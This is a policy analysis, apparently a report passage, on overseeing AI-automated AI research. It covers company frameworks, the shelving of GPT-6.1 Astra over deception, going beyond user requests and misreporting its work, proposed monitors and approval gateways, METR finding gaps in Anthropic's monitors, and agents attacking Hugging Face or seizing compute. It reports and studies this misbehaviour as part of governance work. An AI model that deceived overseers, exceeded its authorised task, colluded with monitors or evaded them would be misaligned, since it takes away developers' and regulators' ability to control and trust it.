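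Google DeepMind described the danger more broadly in its 2025 framework. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) quotes the company's concern that misuse of models that accelerate AI progress could lead to "the unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models". The word "misuse" fits a thief who uses a stolen model to build another, but it fits less well when a well-intentioned developer automates its own research and then loses track of what its agents are doing.

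OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its voluntary framework, which it said no longer fitted the systems it was building, but in September it was still applying that framework's Critical threshold for hacking. In May it had published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's law and the EU's code of practice. This document covers models that OpenAI has released but covers models it uses internally only "in some cases". The voluntary framework covers major new agents even if OpenAI uses them only internally, so regulators who relied on the legal document alone would have a narrower commitment from OpenAI.

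### What OpenAI did after bad results

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for hacking. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused work on Astra, stopped about two weeks of the reinforcement learning that prepares models for deployment, and put its largest frontier run on hold. OpenAI presented this as a matter of pace in the title of *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold and set out stronger safeguards for its release.

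The threshold did change what OpenAI did, somewhat to the company's disadvantage. But the interruption was short, partly because the framework requires OpenAI to halt only until it has specified sufficient safeguards, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. The same rule would apply if a model reached Critical for self-improvement. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, would recommend what to do, senior management could accept or reject the advice, and a board committee would oversee the decision. A government that wanted more assurance could ask OpenAI to write down the safeguards before any model reached the threshold, and have an outside evaluator confirm that they worked before development resumed.

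A different kind of result led OpenAI to decide against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. It confirmed the decision on 28 September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on keeping to its authorised task and the other on reporting what it had done.

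This is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a launch because of its own tests. OpenAI had already promoted the model as the best available at software engineering and several other kinds of work, so shelving it must have been expensive. The two evaluations also suited research automation, which depends on agents that stay within their instructions and report honestly on what they did.

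The decision to shelve the release is weaker evidence that a company would restrain its own research, because the company can still use a shelved model to write code and run experiments. Jain said OpenAI wanted its model development to be safe whether a model stayed in the company or went to users, so it should also limit internal use of a deceptive model. An evaluator could check whether it did by asking which staff and agents still had access to GPT-6.1 Astra after September, and for what tasks.

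GPT-6.1 Astra also had an identifiable fault. Engineers can retrain a deceptive model and test it again. If a company finds that its research has become twice as fast, there may be no faulty model to fix. The company has to ask whether its staff can still supervise the work, and slow it down if they cannot.

### Routine development and self-improvement

A rule about self-improvement should not apply to every engineer who asks a model to fix a bug. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first article in a series from the Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards.

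Asking about configurations is useful because one model can be used in very different ways. At one company, an engineer might ask an agent to speed up the code that loads training data, and then test the result. At another, copies of the same agent might choose changes to the training process, test them, grade the results and use the best changes in the next model, with no person involved until the end. The model would get the same score on an evaluator's test at both companies, so the evaluator would have to examine the second company's permissions and records to find out that it alone comes close to a closed loop.

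The Institute for Security and Technology says on its project page that people broadly agree on the need for a new kind of oversight but not on its form. It is working with developers and researchers on guidance for managing the risks. The developers' help is valuable because they know which configurations they use, but they also stand to benefit if most of those are classed as routine.

Ginns and colleagues propose sorting the work by how hard it would be to undo. Before a project starts, human researchers would assign the expected actions to risk tiers. Agents could do routine work at full speed, but they would need a person's written approval to change the training process for the next model or the tests it would have to pass. This seems the most practical way to decide which work needs approval, because an auditor could check whether the rule was followed without deciding whether recursive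 self-improvement had begun.

### What human approval would mean

In 2024, an international group of scientists, including Turing Award winners, proposed a red line that would forbid AI from upgrading itself or any other AI without "explicit human approval and assistance". As Clymer and colleagues point out, nobody has settled what would count as meaningful approval.

The rule cannot mean that a person must approve every action. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026 alone, and a person who spent one second on each would need over 30 years without sleep. But if a manager could approve a whole year's research in advance, the rule would hardly restrict anything. The proposal also leaves open who should approve (an engineer, the board or a public official) and how well that person must understand the work. Read strictly, the word "assistance" would also forbid fully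 automated research even if someone had approved it, since people would have to do part of the work themselves.

Ginns and colleagues would require a person to approve each successor model before the company creates or promotes it. OpenAI has a similar but less specific aim. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (21 September 2026), it says it plans to build an automated AI researcher while finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop.

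A signature is only useful if the person could have refused and knew enough to do so. Ginns and colleagues therefore surround it with other controls:

- **A gateway.** Research agents would work in a closed environment and could act outside it only through a piece of ordinary software, which would record every action and could stop any of them.
- **Two monitors.** A model from the same developer would check every action. A second model, from a different developer, would check a sample of the routine actions and have to approve all the others, in case the first shared the research agent's blind spots or colluded with it.
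- **An outside panel.** Any monitor could freeze the work, but only a person on an independent review panel could unfreeze it. The panel would report to a government body and could bypass the company's board.

Ginns and colleagues tested this design on paper against five invented incidents based on behaviour seen in experiments, and concluded that it would have stopped three of them before they took effect. That is a modest result for such an elaborate system, which nobody has yet built. The second monitor would also let a competitor's model read the company's most valuable research. They accept that the company would have to agree to this or be compelled by law.

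### Four safeguards from 2025

Clymer and colleagues describe the safeguards developers should have in place before AI does most of their research. Their paper came from a two-day workshop of 20 people from universities, companies, civil society and government, and its authors work at institutions in China and the West. They propose two safeguards for each of two thresholds.

A company reaches the first threshold when losing its AI agents would cost it more productivity than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. By then, it should:

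1. thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its systems and satisfies itself that they are safe;
2. be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting training runs that nobody authorised.

The second threshold concerns AI that can improve quickly, say within a year, to the point where it could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions, with little human help and fairly little computing power. By then, a company should:

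3. quickly tell its home government about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research, including from models it uses only internally;
4. have security good enough to stop well-funded attackers, its own staff and its own AI systems from stealing its critical software.

A major advantage of the first threshold is that managers can estimate it. If output is proportional to the number of staff, laying off half the staff halves output, so a company crosses the threshold once agents more than double what its staff produce. Anthropic's research staff estimated their own gain at about fourfold in the March 2026 survey, so Anthropic has crossed the threshold even if the true gain was only slightly more than half that.

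The second safeguard should therefore already be in place there. But when METR attacked Anthropic's monitors that same month, it found gaps in them. If a company meets a deadline only after an outsider finds such gaps, it has not really met the deadline. Clymer and colleagues warned in 2025 that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

The second threshold is much harder to apply because nobody can safely test whether an AI system could reach such destructive abilities within a year. The paper acknowledges that this may never happen. It calls both thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", so crossing one would not oblige anyone to act. Even so, a government could adopt the third safeguard now, since a duty to report a serious danger would be a small burden in years when none appeared.

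### A year's progress in six months

A hypothetical case shows how the existing rules would work together. Larkfield is an American developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It has signed the White House Accord and has testing agreements with CAISSI and AISI. In March 2027, its researchers find that its newest internal model has gained as much in six months as earlier models gained in a year. No agent has misbehaved, and Larkfield plans no public launch before September.

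At first only a few researchers and executives will know about the result, and they will probably argue about whether it is real. METR's estimate for Anthropic varied widely with the method of analysis, so Larkfield's chief scientist could sincerely call the doubling a quirk of the benchmarks. If the result holds up and AI is a plausible cause, it would meet a threshold like Anthropic's but fall far short of OpenAI's fivefold test, which requires a year's progress in about ten weeks.

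| Arrangement | Who outside Larkfield would learn of it | What Larkfield would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements with CAISSI and AISI | Nobody, unless Larkfield volunteers the information | Nothing |
| Embedded team, if it hosted one on METR's terms at Anthropic | The evaluators, soon; the public later, with redactions | Let them publish their conclusions |
| White House Accord | The hired auditor, if the audit happens to cover the pace of research | Fix any control that does not work as intended |
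| California and New York laws | A state office, if Larkfield has assessed the catastrophic risk from internal use | Include that assessment in its next confidential summary |
| EU code of practice, if it has signed | The AI Office, once the model goes on the market | Describe how it used the model to develop others |
| Compulsory reports proposed in the Cambridge paper | Officials and outside auditors | Report the pace, and obey any legal speed limit |
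| Institute for Progress plan | CAISSI, if Larkfield chooses to share the figures | Nothing, though officials might encourage it to move staff and chips to other work |

Incident-reporting rules would not help, because a faster pace of research is not an incident. If Larkfield told nobody until its September launch, six more months would have passed, which at the new pace means another year's worth of progress.

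Under every arrangement now in force, Larkfield's executives would make the decision, along with its directors if they heard about it. AISI could brief ministers if Larkfield informed it, but ministers could not order an American company to stop. The Super Intelligence Force could summon the executives, but it has no published power to make them change anything. Only the Cambridge paper's proposal would give the decision to a public authority, and a legislature would have to have passed the law beforehand.

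A doubling does not prove that Larkfield's research is dangerous, so an automatic halt would be excessive. Larkfield should instead have outsiders repeat the calculation within a few weeks and tell CAISSI in confidence. It should also test whether its staff can still find faults deliberately planted in the agents' work. Until those results arrive, it should not give its agents new permissions or start its next main training run. If the staff miss many of the faults, the delay should last until they can find them.

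No outsider could currently hold Larkfield to any of this. Its directors would also know that a delay might put Larkfield behind its competitors, so they might agree to one only if those competitors slowed down too.

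## Does oversight work if rivals do not accept it?

Larkfield's directors would have a serious argument for refusing to delay alone. A developer that slows down while its competitors carry on loses customers, investors and eventually staff. Its restraint may not make anyone safer, because the most capable model will come from a company that worried less about the danger. The stakes are higher between countries because the same models can break into networks and perhaps help design weapons. If the United States restrained its developers and China did not, Americans might face the same danger from a stronger adversary, and there might be no inspectors in the laboratories that mattered most.

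People who run the companies accept much of this. The July 2026 staff letter, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories include Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

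Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. The comparison fits if winning is worth the risk. If an accident would ruin the winner too, each company would rather slow down provided the others do, but it lacks evidence about whether they will.

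Anthropic has described its own position in the second way. According to Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, the company wrote in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so "in a verifiable manner". In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) also questions the common view that coordination is hopeless. She points out that four of the people apparently giving in to the arms race say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk.

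A rival's refusal to admit inspectors is also a poor reason for a company to turn them away, though it is a much better reason to hesitate over a long delay. Research can continue during an inspection, as it did when METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks studying the pace of research at Anthropic. Inspection takes up staff time and could leak secrets, but a company benefits from learning that its monitors miss things.

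### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

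Under pacing, as Amodei defines it, companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study how that happens. He believes an extra year or two of such work, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk.

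His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators ongoing access.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

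*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies responded within nine hours by endorsing a slower pace. Murphy (2026) reported that day, in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, that Altman and Musk supported the call. Altman said he would welcome a federal framework but that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

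Companies can easily endorse a slowdown when nobody has specified how much anyone must slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI said it would hold off this year while it continued its safety work. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. A joint limit could help it stay ahead even if Amodei's concern is sincere, which is a good reason for someone other than the leading company to set the limit.

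Amodei partly answers the competitive objection with what he calls the "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. The access pledges partly support him, since Altman matched Anthropic's on the day it appeared. But OpenAI then set up narrower pilots, so competitors may copy a promise more readily than they carry it out.

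### The antitrust lawsuit

The Sherman Act of 1890 makes it illegal for American companies to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and an agreement to improve products more slowly looks a lot like such a restraint. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI down. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one.

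The plaintiffs have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Companies that make similar announcements may each have decided alone, and Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators did not depend on other companies promising the same. An agreement among companies to limit how fast they develop AI would be much harder to defend. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. It held, in effect, that a trade group cannot justify restraining competition by claiming that competition is unsafe.

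Uncertainty about the law may also discourage cooperation that would probably be legal, such as sharing safety test results. The Lawfare author has argued since March that it already does, and that policymakers could give clearer protection. Guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission would be the quickest remedy. The two agencies issued guidance on sharing information about cyber threats in 2014, and the Institute for Progress wants something similar for companies that share intelligence about competitors copying their models.

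Guidance has a serious limit, however, because it tells companies only when the agencies will sue. Private plaintiffs can sue too, and consumers brought the September case. The Institute for Progress sees a related problem in a bill that would protect some sharing of threat information. As drafted, the bill gives companies a defence that they would probably raise only after long and expensive document exchanges. The think tank wants courts to dismiss protected cases promptly instead.

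A formal antitrust exemption would protect companies better, but they could use it to disguise an ordinary cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks until the federal government takes the lead. A narrow exemption could reduce this risk if officials attended the talks and published what the companies agreed. The Defense Production Act already lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims, though the current president has shown no interest in using it to slow AI.

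The simplest solution is a law that sets the limit itself. Each company could then comply without an agreement with its competitors, and American companies may lobby together for such a law without breaking antitrust rules. Amodei moved in this direction in November. His second essay outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

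A law would also answer the competitive objection within the United States, since no American rival could gain by refusing oversight. The Institute for Progress thinks the government could probably enforce domestic limits today without new technology, because companies fear legal action. Inspectors can read logs and question staff, and courts can punish companies that lie. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's earlier plan put an international agreement first.

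### How far Chinese developers are behind

American law cannot bind developers in China, so it matters how much time the American lead allows. AISI's July 2026 hacking measurements put the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind closed models, and Kimi K3 also trailed the American leaders.

These results do not measure how well Chinese models do AI research. Neither does the eight-month lead that the Institute for Progress estimates from past trends. Such comparisons mostly use models that outsiders can test, so they leave out the stronger models that American companies, and possibly Chinese ones, keep to themselves.

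Research also needs chips for experiments. The think tank estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China, so a Chinese company with an equally good research agent could test far fewer of its ideas. The US advantage in producing computing power is larger, at 50 to 100 times, but China narrows the gap by buying some American chips legally, smuggling others, having some made abroad through front companies, and renting the best ones through cloud services. The White House has asserted that Kimi K3's developer trained it on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

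A simple calculation shows how much of their lead American developers might lose in a slowdown. Suppose they are ahead by eight months of progress at the pace of early 2025 (the "old pace").

| American pace | Chinese pace | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the old pace | Old pace | Grows by a month every month |
| Old pace | Old pace | Stays at eight months |
| Half the old pace | Old pace | Disappears after 16 months |
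| Old pace | Twice the old pace | Disappears after eight months |

METR estimates that Anthropic's models have recently improved about twice as fast as before. If the whole American industry had sped up that much, it could return to its old pace and keep its lead, as long as Chinese developers had not sped up too. Amodei similarly argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage. But if Chinese companies also automated their research and doubled their pace, the same slowdown would eliminate the American lead in well under a year.

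The calculation assumes that the two countries progress independently, but Chinese companies train some models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. An American industry estimate cited by the Institute for Progress suggests that stopping it could add about seven months to the lead. If so, slower American progress would also slow those Chinese companies. A spy who copied an American model, however, could erase the lead overnight.

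Much less is known about how Chinese authorities examine AI research automation. In July 2025, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, included uncontrolled AI research and development among seven risks it assessed, and found that no model it tested had crossed even its early warning line. The assessment shows that Chinese researchers take the danger seriously enough to measure it. But it covered only models, which are now old, and did not show how much research Chinese companies had handed to agents.

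### What an agreement would have to verify

To check an agreement on automated research, each side would have to know where the other's AI chips are, whether those chips are training a model or running one, and what the running models are working on. Each is harder to find out than the one before.

Large data centres are fairly easy to find because they use a lot of electricity and give off heat. Intelligence agencies can look for them with satellites and infrared sensors, and compare what they find with records of chip sales. The Institute for Progress likens this to tracking nuclear material. The search would have to extend beyond the United States and China, because developers from both countries also use data centres elsewhere.

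Anyone who can meter a data centre's power use can also detect a large training run, because thousands of chips work in step for weeks and produce big, coordinated peaks. Running a finished model usually draws less power, and draws it more evenly. An operator could try to disguise one as the other, and nobody yet knows how well metering could tell them apart in that case.

Automated research is much harder to detect because an agent designing an experiment may look the same from outside as a model answering customers' questions. The experiments can be small and scattered across many sites, and a better algorithm may be a few lines of code that a researcher could carry home on a memory stick. Some possible rules would be even harder to check. The Institute for Progress says it may be impossible in principle to verify a rule that allowed reinforcement learning only for making models better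 aligned.

Better algorithms also weaken any rule based on the size of a training run. The computing power needed to reach a given ability may be falling at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 next year and 1,000 the year after, so a fixed limit would soon miss the models it was meant to cover.

The think tank describes four methods that might help:

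| Method | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Meters in data centres | Whether chips are training or running models | Operators can disguise the work or tamper with the meter |
| Security features in chips | Which code a chip is running | Today's features are limited, and chipmakers would have to improve them |
| Spot checks that repeat some of the computing | Whether declared work matches what the chips did | Cannot reveal work on undeclared chips |
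| A trusted AI inspector that reads records, reports only whether the rules were kept, then erases its memory | What agents were researching | The inspected side could prepare material that deceives the inspector |

The AI inspector is the most promising option for research automation because it could read the contents of the work without revealing them to a rival. It is also the hardest to trust, because a government would have to rely on an AI system to report honestly on other AI systems, possibly more capable ones, and tests have shown that models cheat and misreport what they did.

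None of these methods is ready, and by some optimistic estimates barely 50 people worldwide work on them. Governments that wanted a reliable agreement today would probably need large-scale inspections or data centre shutdowns, which is why the Institute for Progress warns that "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

### A consortium to build the tools

The Institute for Progress proposes an AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC), which CAISSI and industry would lead jointly. It would decide what governments and companies need to verify and by when, give grants, and advise diplomats on which agreements they could check. Companies might also use its tools to prove to each other, for example, that they had left dangerous virology data out of a model's training.

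Engineers need expensive hardware to build prototypes and try to break them. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions, more than CAISSI's annual allocation. The plan therefore relies on companies to donate equipment and on philanthropists to fund much of the work. The consortium would also coordinate a pilot data centre to show that the methods work together at an acceptable cost.

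The most original part of the proposal is a contest in which each team, perhaps from a company or a national AI institute, would get a small cluster and sign a mock agreement with the others, such as one that allows running models but not training them. Teams could win prizes for breaking the agreement undetected or proving that another team had broken it. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, since anyone bound by a real agreement would have strong reasons to cheat. But the think tank admits that no contest would match the efforts of a determined intelligence service.

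American leadership might also make other governments trust the tools less. The Institute for Progress accepts this in return for speed. That seems risky, because the tools are meant to convince China. Opening the designs to foreign experts from the start might save time later.

### The diplomatic record

Governments have cooperated more on how to test models than on what to do about the results. The ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes Britain and the United States, published its first guidance on good evaluation practice in July 2026. Shared methods would let one government rely more on another's results, but they do not require any developer to submit a model.

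China is not a member of the international network of AI safety institutes, although it has set up similar institutes of its own. The Institute for Progress wants the network to work with the Chinese institutes on verification and on guidelines for automated research. Some Chinese companies set a precedent for taking part when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments alongside American companies at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

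The US and Chinese governments have also begun to talk directly. Around a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his second essay. A hotline doesn't require either government to slow down or open its data centres, but it could stop one from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack.

According to ABC News, Amodei ranks possible agreements by difficulty. He thinks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, is the most feasible. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. The comparison works for incentives, since both sides kept enough weapons to deter an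 attack, but it is weaker for verification. Inspectors could count missiles, but they have no agreed unit for the speed of research.

President Trump has rejected international controls. In September 2026 he wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). A year earlier, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies at the United Nations. The administration's position leaves room for a hotline or a bargain with China, but very little for a global inspectorate.

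Britain hopes to find a middle way. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the UK as an honest broker for a global agreement, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported. The G20, a group of the world's largest economies, includes both the United States and China, and Britain leads it in 2027. On 30 November Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for its members to sign at a summit in November 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

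- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good, including science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The guardrail on independent checks matters most for AI research automation. If the standards required companies to show experts how they use AI in their research, as well as the finished model, signatories would have a specific rule to put into their own laws. The announcement contains no speed limit and no method of verification, so countries may find it easier to sign but also to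 ignore.

The timetable is slow for the problem Burnham describes. He told MPs that recursive self-improvement had come much closer in recent months, yet the signing is a year away. If METR's estimate holds, Anthropic's models would by then have made two years of progress at the old pace. Britain also plans to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting for agreement makes sense for limits on research, which could drive developers elsewhere, but it makes less sense for giving AISI legal independence or requiring companies in Britain to report how they use AI in research, because neither measure needs another country's consent.
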